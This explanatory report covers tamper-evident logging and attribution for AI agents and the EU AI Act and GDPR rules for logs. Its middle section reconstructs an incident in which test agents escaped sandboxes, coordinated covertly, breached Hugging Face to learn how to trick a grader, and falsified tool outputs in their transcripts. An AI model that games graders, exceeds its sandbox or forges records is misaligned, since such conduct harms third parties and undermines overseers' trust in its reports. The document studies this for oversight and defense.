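The fourth row depends on whether the log of approvals is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between proving a violation and proving that none occurred. The shop can prove a violation with one authenticated payment and a complete log of approvals. To prove that no refund broke the rule, it would need independent records in which any violation would have appeared.

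All of this applies to rules that a program can check. The paper leaves rules that depend on meaning, such as whether a text could identify a customer, to future research. The complaint in its own example may well involve such a rule. A full record could show who approved the email, but someone would still have to read the email to judge whether it disclosed too much.

### Missing phases and phase markers

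Phase coverage does not help an auditor distinguish a refund that needed no approval from one whose approval event got lost, and *Auditable Agents* suggests that software may have to mark the beginning and end of each phase. For two refunds, the markers might be:

```
14:05:12  order 8812  approval started
14:06:50  order 8812  approval ended: yes
14:20:31  order 8790  approval skipped: 20 is within the limit of 25
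```

Unless the question was still open, a start marker without an end marker would be a warning sign, like a call without a final event in Agentao. If a refund had neither a start marker nor a "skipped" entry, the auditor would know the record was incomplete. But the same software writes the markers and runs the approval check, so one bug could affect both. The paper describes the problem as unsolved.

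### Security findings in six open-source projects

The first experiment tests whether existing agents meet even basic security conditions. It uses Agent Audit, a program that inspects an agent's code and configuration without running the agent. An archived report covers six projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. Agent Audit produced 617 findings, rated 269 of them (44%) critical and placed 134 (22%) in its highest confidence tier. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

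These are warnings, and some may be false. In *Agent Audit*, Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) report that the program found 40 of 42 known vulnerabilities, with 6 false alarms, on a benchmark they built themselves. Results on real software can be much worse. In a separate scan of the AI assistant OpenClaw, automatic triage classified 615 of 680 findings (90%) as likely false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide privileges. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that Agent Audit found no validated vulnerabilities in Langflow, a tool for building agents.

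Even a real vulnerability is weak evidence about a project's records. If an agent passes an attacker's command to a database, a good log will still contain that command. Agent Audit's findings, which the paper calls a proxy, don't measure how fully the six projects record approvals or refusals, so they are better evidence of insecure code than of poor auditability.

### The cost of checking and recording each call

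The second experiment tests whether checks and protected records would slow agents down. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a program that intercepts each tool call, scans its arguments and checks it against rules. The program allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and adds a signed entry to a log. On a local installation, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, and 1% of calls took longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A model usually takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the shop's customers would not notice the delay.

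*Auditable Agents* presents the 8.3 milliseconds as the time taken by checks and tamper-evident records together, but Yuan and colleagues do not list signing or hashing among the steps they timed. Hashing would add little, since *Governed MCP* (2026) measured 0.73 microseconds per decision for that step in a similar system. The total also varies with the design. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, reports a median of 53 milliseconds for a check that produces a signed record. For a 40-euro refund, waiting for Maria would take much longer than either.

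Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set that its developers chose. It wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries with "or" in a condition. It neither checks nor records calls that bypass its software.

### Finding the responsible agent after the names are gone

The third experiment concerns text that several agents wrote together but that no longer carries their names, for example because someone copied it into a report. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a secret key that slightly changes which tokens its model tends to choose. An auditor with all the keys moves a window of 64 tokens along the text and calculates which key fits each part best. With four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent.

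A harder test used transcripts of failed runs, in which a model had to name the agent responsible for the failure. The table gives the share of correct answers across three ways of asking:

| Transcript | Agents without keys | Agents with keys |
|---|---|---|
| Names intact | 35–54% | 33–54% |
| Names removed | 0–4% | 22–24% |

The keys clearly helped, but the model still failed to name the right agent in more than three-quarters of cases. They hardly helped it find the step that caused the failure, which it identified correctly in 4% to 15% of cases with keys and 3% to 10% without. The test removed only the names and left the messages in place, which is a milder loss than a missing log.

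The method requires every agent to use its key from the start. Nian and colleagues did not test it against anyone trying to remove or forge the signal. It would be of limited use to the shop because it identifies who wrote a text, and a payment contains no such text.

All three tools come from overlapping teams that include several of the paper's researchers. The researchers acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their case and that they have not yet fully audited a deployed system.

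### Three entries in a hash chain

*Auditable Agents* ranks the protection of a record on four levels: none, append-only storage, a hash chain and signatures. Suppose the shop's log has these three entries:

```
1  14:05:12  refund of 40 euros on order 8812 held
2  14:06:50  Maria approves
3  14:07:03  refund paid
```

*Append-only storage* accepts new entries but does not allow old ones to be changed or deleted. It stops an employee with ordinary access from altering the record, but an administrator who can turn off the restriction could replace Maria's name without leaving a trace in the entries.

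In a *hash chain*, each entry also stores a hash of its own content joined to the previous hash:

```
h1 = H("GENESIS" + entry 1)
h2 = H(h1 + entry 2)
h3 = H(h2 + entry 3)
```

"GENESIS" is a fixed starting value that *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses in its example software. Suppose h2 starts with 9c07. If someone changes "Maria" to "Jonas", the hash of entry 2 might start with 41d8, and a verification program would report a mismatch at that entry. To hide the change, the person would have to recalculate h2 and h3. Anyone with full write access to the log can do this, because the hash function is public.

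A *signature* makes this harder. The software signs each hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Someone who can write to the log but lacks the private key cannot sign the recalculated hashes.

To check the first entry against the latest hash, a program has to recalculate every hash in between. *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists* says this takes a lot of computation for long chains. It should not matter much for the shop, because a million hashes take less than a second at the speed *Governed MCP* measured.

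### What each protection can detect

The last column below covers the case where someone outside the shop also keeps a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries.

| Problem | Append-only storage | Hash chain | Chain with signatures | Chain with an outside copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee edits entry 2 | Stops it | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it |
| An employee deletes entry 3 | Stops it | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it |
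| The operator edits entry 2 and recalculates the chain | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it only if the operator lacks the key | Detects it |
| The software writes a false approval | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| The software never records a refund | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

If someone deletes entry 3, the chain alone doesn't reveal it, because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a log of this kind, therefore lets the verifier check the log against a hash and an entry count stored elsewhere. The shop could send both to an outside auditor every midnight. This would expose later changes to the entries recorded up to that point, but someone in control of the log could still rewrite the current day's entries without detection.

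Signatures protect the log only from people who do not have the key. *Auditable Agents* puts signed records on the highest level because outsiders can verify them without relying on the original system. But if the shop holds the key, it can change entry 2 and sign a new chain, so outsiders still have to trust the shop. Signing an old log also doesn't show whether anyone changed it beforehand.

In an older design by Schneier and Kelsey, summarized in *An online algorithm for generating fractal hash chains* (2007), the logging machine erases its old secrets as the log grows, and a trusted server keeps the starting secret for verification. So someone who breaks in after entry 2 cannot alter the first two entries undetected.

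The last two problems arise before an entry reaches the log, so protecting stored entries does not help. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* cites a test with 28 deliberate omissions and false entries. A hash chain flagged none of them when the agent's own software kept the log, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a system for protecting agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, so the shop would still need the comparison with the payment service's log.

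### Deleting a complaint without breaking the chain

If entry 1 contained the customer's complaint, the shop could not delete the text later without breaking the chain, because a verifier needs the whole entry to recalculate h1. The shop can avoid this by putting a *salted commitment* in the entry:

c = H(salt + complaint)

The salt is a long random number, and each complaint gets a new one. The shop keeps the complaint and its salt in a separate store. While both exist, an auditor can recalculate c and confirm that nobody has altered the complaint. When the shop no longer needs the text, or the law requires its deletion, the shop deletes the complaint and the salt from that store and its backups. Entry 1 still contains c, so all three hashes stay the same and the chain remains valid.

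Without a salt, someone could guess a short or predictable payload, as with the plain hash of a customer number. *Technology Review of Blockchain Data Privacy Solutions* (2021) gives a transaction amount as an example. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) uses 32-byte salts, which have 2^256 possible values. The shop has to delete the salt along with the complaint because anyone who had the salt could guess again. But then nobody can use c to check a copy of the complaint that the customer produces later.

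The shop should also record the deletion. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization system for agents, clears old payloads, marks their entries as redacted and records the redaction in the chain. OPA's `erased` list serves the same purpose.

This works only for values that the shop separated from the entry in advance. Maria's name is part of entry 2, so removing it would break the chain. The shop could instead record a staff number and keep the list of names elsewhere. The refund amount has to stay readable in the entry, or no one could tell whether the refund met the 25-euro rule once the payload was gone. *Mandato* (2026), another system for controlling agents, makes this choice for each argument of a tool call and replaces only the sensitive values with commitments.

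### Privacy as a limit on the design

*Auditable Agents* treats privacy as a limit on how a company may collect and keep evidence, not as a sixth dimension. Each of the five dimensions supplies one part of an auditor's verdict. The distinction is consistent, since a log full of card numbers can still show who approved a refund.

However, a company can score well on every measure while exposing its customers. Record fidelity counts only the fields needed to reconstruct an action, so keeping whole complaints would neither raise nor lower the shop's score. The Auditability Card, a six-question form that the paper wants developers to publish about their agents, doesn't address exposure either. Five questions cover the dimensions, and the sixth covers what happens when logs are missing. The shop would need to add a seventh about what the log exposes, to whom and for how long.

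Exposure can also damage the dimensions themselves. For example, if a thief takes an access token from the log and uses it to issue refunds, later entries may attribute those refunds to the support agent. Keeping secrets out of the record therefore helps keep attribution correct.

Auditable Agents lists redaction, restricted access and commitments as possible ways to reconcile privacy with auditing, but does not test which of them leave enough evidence for an audit. The benchmark by Xu and colleagues comes closer, because it measured what a repair program could still detect after each kind of redaction.

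## The 2026 Hugging Face breach: what investigators could reconstruct from agent records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The agents left long transcripts of their actions and reasoning, as well as tens of thousands of messages to one another. Investigators used these records to reconstruct most of the attack, but OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents were responsible.

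### From the break-in to the attribution

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software weakness. Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The sandboxes shared a server that supplied software packages. Agents discovered they could leave messages for one another on it, and some also reached the internet.

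Most of the dates below come from the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published on 26 August. Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents start the message board on which they later coordinate the attack |
| 11 July | Agents obtain data from a Hugging Face production server at 04:38 and run their first command on one at 16:07 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
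| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the connection |

Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack when it reported it to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But it could trace much of what the attacker had done, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Dubach, a blogger who summarized the published accounts, writes that the first action Hugging Face recovered dates from 9 July, two days before the agents entered its production systems.

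On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. The alert two days later concerned separate activity, and at first nothing connected it with Hugging Face. While investigating it, OpenAI's responders preserved files from an outside storage account that the agents had used. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials. Its own investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

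Attributing the attack depended on comparing Hugging Face's records with OpenAI's. The agents had used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, so an account name in Hugging Face's logs could belong to someone who had nothing to do with the attack. OpenAI's transcripts described the attack in detail, but its monitoring of reasoning text had focused on coding agents rather than research tests.

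### Transcripts without times for each action

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a second investigation. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI and interviewed nine of its researchers. They could request data but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems.

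The investigators' two main records were about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the message board. The transcripts included the agents' reasoning text and approximate start and end times, but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not restore the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available.

Wijk and colleagues estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to receive the current time, for example by running a command that prints the date. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. However, known times tend to occur close together, so the test provides little evidence of how accurate the method is over long stretches without one.

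The choice of transcripts mattered even more. For their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A check by OpenAI suggested that these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address. It found 1,196, some of which were already in the first set.

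To check this larger collection, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and the likely author, but not the action, for six more. They concluded that the transcripts included a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the rest disappeared when sandboxes reset, and some transcripts ended early.

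### Counting agents, participants and messages

The figure of about 1,200 agents appears to come from the address search. It found 1,074 transcripts from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers. An agent that only read the board could also match the search.

The figure of about 700 participants depends on a model's judgment. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol review every transcript and mark agents that attacked Hugging Face or clearly helped, for instance by looking for exposed credentials. The count therefore includes both agents that only searched for credentials and agents that ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

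The board contained about 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of files, because agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. Wijk and colleagues used search patterns to group the pieces into 5,855 files, of which they could decode 4,489. They also found about 63,000 separate messages. The published total of over 70,000 messages and files includes a few thousand more that they believe their patterns missed.

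Any agent could post under any name, so the names on the messages did not reliably show who wrote them. On 13 July one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action. Some agents then began signing their messages, and 19 had published keys by the end of that day. A signature could show that the same agent had written two messages, but not that OpenAI had given that agent authority over the others. Investigators got better evidence of authorship by matching messages to transcripts.

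Investigators also had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The two August reports also disagree on how many working Hugging Face credentials an agent found and shared on the morning of 10 July. OpenAI lists 14, while Wijk and colleagues mention two. Neither report explains the difference.

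### Transcripts that the agents had falsified

During the third visit, the investigators found that some transcripts contained false tool results. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". The agents had found ways to change the recorded output, and later to run a different command from the one in the transcript. At least 96 transcripts (about 7%) contain false results. Every case Wijk and colleagues found was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

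OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is compatible with the false results only if the graders and monitors use a different record from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. Neither report confirms that they do.

Tamper-evident storage cannot detect entries that were false when written, but a separate log of the commands that ran could have exposed the mismatch if the agents had no access to it. The copy of the message board may also be inaccurate, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the server, which may have let them edit or delete messages. Wijk and colleagues saw failed attempts to do this and think a significant change is unlikely.

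### What the agents did and why

The recorded actions show what the agents took, including four private code repositories from Hugging Face and a 731-megabyte private file related to CyberGym, a similar test. The download alone doesn't show whether an agent wanted that file for its answers or for clues about how OpenAI scored the test, though either could have been the reason.

The two reports differ on this question. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand the scoring program so that they could trick it. They had GPT-5.6 Sol examine the reasoning text of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

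| Reason for joining | Agents that expressed it | Main reason (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 | 60 |
| Task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 | 30 |

The reasoning text also explains why agents attacked another company when they could already have received a perfect score. By 9 July, they had worked out how to generate the secret codes that were supposed to prove success, and OpenAI did not check how an agent had obtained its code. But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject codes obtained in the wrong way. A log of actions alone would show the attack two days later but not this belief.

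The percentages may be inaccurate because Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the classifications carefully, and many agents expressed both motives. GPT-5.6 Sol, which analyzed the transcripts, was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and its analyses often adopted the viewpoint of the agent in the transcript.

Even a correct reading of the text would not prove why a model acted. One agent wrote that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", but continued, giving as its reasons that its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. This is good evidence that the model could identify the limit it was about to cross, but weaker evidence that these reasons caused its decision, since a model can produce a justification that had little influence on what it did.

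Some evidence about the agents' motive is independent of their own explanations. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. This strongly suggests that the agents looked for other routes because they could not solve the tasks.

Hugging Face had to infer the attacker's motive from the actions recorded in its logs. Adrien Carreira, who helped write its technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and seemed to be exploring what it could do. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a later edit to one of the published accounts replaced a stronger claim about answer keys with a statement about apparent connections. The weaker wording fits the evidence better.

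### What the public versions leave out

OpenAI attested that the transcripts it gave the investigators were unredacted, but it could remove any non-public information from their published report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning text in the published report, while the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also withheld details of the research model's training, the agents' budgets and the sandbox resets, citing intellectual property.

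Some of these omissions make the findings harder to check. For instance, a chart shows when sandboxes reset, but not how many did. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

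Both reports withhold the names of some third parties. OpenAI calls the company that hosted the agents' storage account "Organization 1", and Wijk and colleagues omit search terms that would name services not yet publicly linked to the incident.

The investigation's agreed scope left out more than the redactions did. It covered 26 June to 13 July, so it excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. It also did not include whether training caused the misbehaviour or whether the developer's remedies would work, which METR wants independent investigations to examine, according to The Decoder.

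### Earlier signals and possible alerts

OpenAI had warning signs by about 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were exchanging messages, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after the package server failed, responders discovered an unauthorized administrator account. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on 7 July. At that point, the leaders responsible for incident response had not recognized the significance of the agents' messages.

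Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some could have led to an earlier response. It also estimates that its current monitoring of reasoning text would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate is weaker evidence than a test on an unfamiliar attack would be, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident.

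Other alerts might also have helped. The following table compares OpenAI's event times with the first disclosure of data from a Hugging Face production server, at 04:38 on 11 July. This analysis is not a finding of either investigation.

| Event to alert on | Timing | What responders could have learned |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reaches an outside website after the rebuild | 77 hours before | The network isolation had failed again |
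| An agent posts the first message after the rebuild | 61 hours before | The agents were communicating again |
| An agent shares Hugging Face users' credentials | 19 hours before | Hugging Face was a likely target |
| An agent shares Hugging Face's production credentials | 26 minutes after | The agents had broken in |

The first two alerts would have given OpenAI the most time to stop the tests. The last would have come too late to prevent the break-in, but it could have let OpenAI warn Hugging Face nine days earlier than it did. The scanners that companies use to redact secrets could raise such alerts, though they might miss credentials that agents had encoded.

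A sandbox denial could also have served as a warning. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then found another route. A single blocked connection may mean little, but one followed by a successful outside connection from the same agent deserves immediate attention.

Alerts on unusual entries in the part of the package server that held the board might have caused few false alarms. Wijk and colleagues estimate that, excluding the messages, less than 5% of the entries there looked like ordinary use. But the earlier signals show that detection alone was not enough. The June alert could have stopped the test only if OpenAI had required staff to pause an evaluation when agents communicated without permission. Its new procedure is closer to such a rule, since responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within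 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

OpenAI took even longer to discover that its agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. They did so on 18 June, but the company learned of it only in August, at least 44 days later. Hugging Face had noticed the attack on its systems, disclosed it publicly and kept records that OpenAI could compare with its own.

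## European law: the duty to keep logs and the duty to keep less personal data

Investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack because both companies had kept records. In the European Union, the AI Act requires logs for some AI systems, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how much personal data a company may keep in those logs. If the shop is in the EU, the GDPR applies to its refund agent, but the AI Act's logging duties probably do not.

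### Which agents have to keep logs

The logging duties cover *high-risk* systems. This classification depends on what a system is for, so being an agent is generally not enough to make a system high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as identifying people remotely by their faces, screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. Some systems in these areas are exempt because they pose no significant risk. Annex I covers regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, where an AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component.

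*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technology codes, which show which kinds of system an assessment body is qualified to examine. It also clarifies that a system used solely for convenience or user assistance is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

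Refunding a broken lamp is not one of the listed uses. If the shop used the same model and software to rank applicants for warehouse jobs, the new agent would probably be high-risk.

### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Three articles divide the work:

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, who develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name | Make the system able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
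| 19 | The provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | The deployer, who uses the system under its own authority | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

A company that builds a high-risk agent for its own use can have all three duties. "Lifetime" in Article 12 refers to the system's ability to record, so the company does not have to keep every entry until it retires the system.

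The retention period for logs must be at least six months and must suit the system's purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, other EU or national law can provide otherwise, "in particular" data protection law. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial law already requires.

Some tools keep logs for less than six months by default. Styra's management software, for example, archives policy decisions for 14 days, so a deployer with no other copy would have to extend that period. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, warns that a system may also outlive the contract with the hosting company that stores its logs. The deployer should therefore export the logs before the contract ends.

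### What events the logs have to cover

The European Commission's *Article 12* gives three purposes for the logs. For the agent that ranks job applicants, they would mean recording events that help to:

- identify risks and substantial modifications, such as a new model that starts rejecting older applicants
- support the provider's monitoring of the system after its release
- let the deployer monitor the system in operation.

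The Act turns these purposes into a list of required fields only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the people who verified the result, and the input data if the search found a match.

For other systems, engineers have to decide which fields the purposes require. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends logging the model's runs, partly to identify inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. This could lead a company to store applicants' letters. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and tool calls are not enough when people and AI systems work together, mainly because they omit how people delegate work and exercise oversight. This is a proposed reading of the law, but it has a practical basis, since a list of tool calls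 would not show whether a recruiter had reviewed a rejection.

The amended Act provides for Commission guidelines on Articles 12 and 26, which may settle some of these questions. Until then, the choice of log fields deserves care because Article 26(6) applies to the logs that the system "automatically" generates. If a system writes every applicant's letter into its log, a literal reading of the Article could extend the six-month retention duty to all those letters.

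### When the duties start to apply

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It left the text of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged. The new dates are:

| System | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly from that date |
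| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if the design has not changed |

Under the exemption for older systems, a recruitment agent that went on sale in November 2027 might never have to meet Article 12 if its design stayed the same. But agents often receive new models and tools, so the provider would have to consider whether each update was a significant change.

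The Commission can also limit the logging duties in Articles 12 and 19 for some Annex I products if other legislation gives equal protection. For machinery, the European Union moved the requirements into separate legislation, which must reflect the AI Act's rules on logs by 2 August 2028.

The Omnibus also lets the AI Office, part of the Commission, order a company to retain data needed to check compliance. The Office can do this where the same company provides both the model and the system, or where the system belongs to a very large online platform or search engine. It could therefore issue such an order to Anthropic over Claude Code. It normally couldn't do so for the shop's refund agent, because the shop built the agent on another company's model.

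### What the GDPR requires of a log

A log with the names removed can still fall under the GDPR. Order number 8812 is personal data if the shop can use it to look up the customer. A keyed hash of her customer number is also personal data for the shop, because the shop has the key and can link the hash to her. The record of Maria's approval is personal data about Maria.

Five of the GDPR's rules are especially relevant to agent records:

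| Rule | Consequence for the refund log |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The shop has to state why it collects the data and cannot reuse it for an incompatible purpose |
| Data minimisation | The log may contain only personal data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for that purpose |
| Storage limitation | The shop cannot keep the data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires |
| Security | Protection has to match the risk, for example through encryption and restricted access |
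| Erasure | A customer can require deletion in certain cases, subject to exceptions |

"For security" is a weak statement of purpose because it could justify keeping almost anything. "To establish who authorized a disputed refund" is more useful because it justifies recording the amount, the rule and the approver, but not every message in the conversation. If the shop later wanted to use the log to measure how quickly Maria works, it would have to assess that purpose separately.

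Minimisation also requires data to be adequate, so a log can contain too little. If the log omitted the approver, the shop would be keeping data about the customer but couldn't answer the question it collected the data to answer. The GDPR also requires companies to be able to demonstrate that they comply, and they need some records to do that.

If the shop's agent is not high-risk, the AI Act's six-month rule does not justify keeping its log. The shop needs another reason, such as accounting law or the possibility of a legal claim. For a high-risk system, datenschutz-notizen, a German data protection publication, describes the six months as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. However, Article 26(6) does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise, and the GDPR's right to erasure, in turn, does not cover data that a company needs to comply with a legal obligation. The Omnibus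 confirms that, apart from two specific exceptions, the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, but it does not specify which fields of an agent's log a company may keep.

### A customer asks the shop to erase her data

Suppose Ana received her 40-euro refund on 6 October 2026 and asks the shop on 10 January 2027 to erase everything it has about her. The shop plans to keep refund records for several years. The GDPR normally requires the shop to respond by 10 February, but allows an extension for complex requests.

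The planned retention period does not settle the request, because the shop set that period itself. Ana may have a right to erasure if the shop no longer needs the data, or if she objects and the shop has no overriding reason to continue. The shop may be able to keep data that it needs to comply with a law or to establish or defend a legal claim. It therefore has to examine the record field by field:

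| Part of the record | Possible reason to keep it | Weakness of that reason |
|---|---|---|
| Order number, amount, date and payment reference | Tax and accounting law; a dispute over payment | The accounting system may already have the required copy |
| Policy decision, rule version and Maria's approval | Evidence that someone authorized the refund | The reason weakens once a dispute is no longer likely |
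| Keyed hash of Ana's customer number | Detecting repeated or fraudulent refunds | The shop may not need to link refunds for several years |
| Ana's address, returned by the order lookup | Little, once the agent has checked the order | The order system has its own copy |
| The text of her complaint | A dispute over what she reported | Ana accepted the refund, and nobody disputes it |
| The model's full input and reasoning text | A suspected prompt injection | Nobody suspects one in this run |
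| A card number or access token | None for investigating the refund | The record should not have contained it |

The first two rows have the strongest case for retention. Even there, a law that requires an accounting entry does not automatically justify a second copy in a trace. The shop could keep the order number in the security record, so that an investigator can find the accounting entry, and remove from the security record any other details that the entry already contains.

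Keeping the complaint is harder to justify. Suppose Ana wrote that she could not return the lamp because she was in hospital. The text then contains health data, which is subject to stricter rules under the GDPR, and the refund decision did not depend on it. Keeping the sentence because it might be useful in a future investigation would be hard to reconcile with data minimisation.

The answer could change if Ana also claimed that the shop had promised her 60 euros. Her complaint and the agent's reply would then be evidence in a dispute, and deleting them could harm her case as well as the shop's. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to contest an agent's actions afterwards, which requires some record of them. The shop might restrict access to the conversation until the dispute ended and then delete it.

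Once the shop decides what to erase, it has to find every copy. Copies may be in the session transcript, the content store, the tracing vendor's systems, the SIEM and the backups. The GDPR generally requires the shop to tell others who received the data that it has been erased, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the shop stored the complaint's text outside the log and recorded a salted commitment to it in the log, it can delete the text without breaking the log's hash chain.

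The entry recording the deletion needs only the date, the request number and the categories of data erased, because a copy of the complaint would keep the data that the deletion was meant to remove.

### What the Singapore and NIST guidance adds

International guidance often recommends more detailed logs than Article 12 requires. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The report advises developers to record inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces that include rejected plans and show how retrieved information influenced a decision.

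Reasoning text was valuable in the Hugging Face investigation, but those transcripts came from a security test, while the shop's come from conversations with customers. A reasoning trace about Ana could repeat her mention of the hospital. It could also include speculation that she was lying about the lamp, which would be new personal data that she never provided and that might be false.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can target logs, which need their own protection. They also claim that regulators are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. They cite Article 12 as an example, but its text explicitly requires only that logging be automatic and does not mention tamper evidence or reasoning traces. The Singapore Consensus describes itself as "not a policy document", so the shop could not rely on it as a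 legal obligation to keep Ana's messages.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has approached the subject through agents' identities. NIST (2026) requested public feedback on a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). A response by Project Navi shows that the topics include auditing and *non-repudiation*, which means having enough evidence that someone who took an action cannot credibly deny it later. An agent's log can provide such evidence only if the agent cannot alter it. Project Navi proposes separating the untrusted agent from a broker and from the program that carries out privileged actions. If the broker also kept the log, the agent could not rewrite it.

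The NIST paper discusses a possible project and is not binding. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the NIST paper received over 600 formal responses.

The shop can protect a log from the agent and still practise data minimisation. A short record needs the same protection as a long one, and the shop can let a separate, recorded process delete payload.

### Separate stores and retention periods

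Keeping facts and payload in separate stores reduces the conflict between detailed logs and minimisation. The shop could add a third store for incidents:

| Store | Contents | Access | Example period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Action, amount, authority, policy decision and approval | Security and finance staff | As long as accounting rules or possible claims justify |
| Payload | Messages, tool results and any reasoning text | A few investigators, for a stated reason | 30 days |
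| Incident file | Payload from runs under investigation | The investigators on that case | Until the case and any related claims end |

These periods are examples, and the shop would have to justify its own. If the system were high-risk, the shop would also have to check whether the payload was part of the logs that Article 26(6) requires it to keep for six months.

Keeping payloads for a short period limits what a thief can take. If the agent handled 1,000 conversations a day, the payload store would contain about 30,000 conversations at any time with a 30-day retention period, and about 182,000 with a six-month period.

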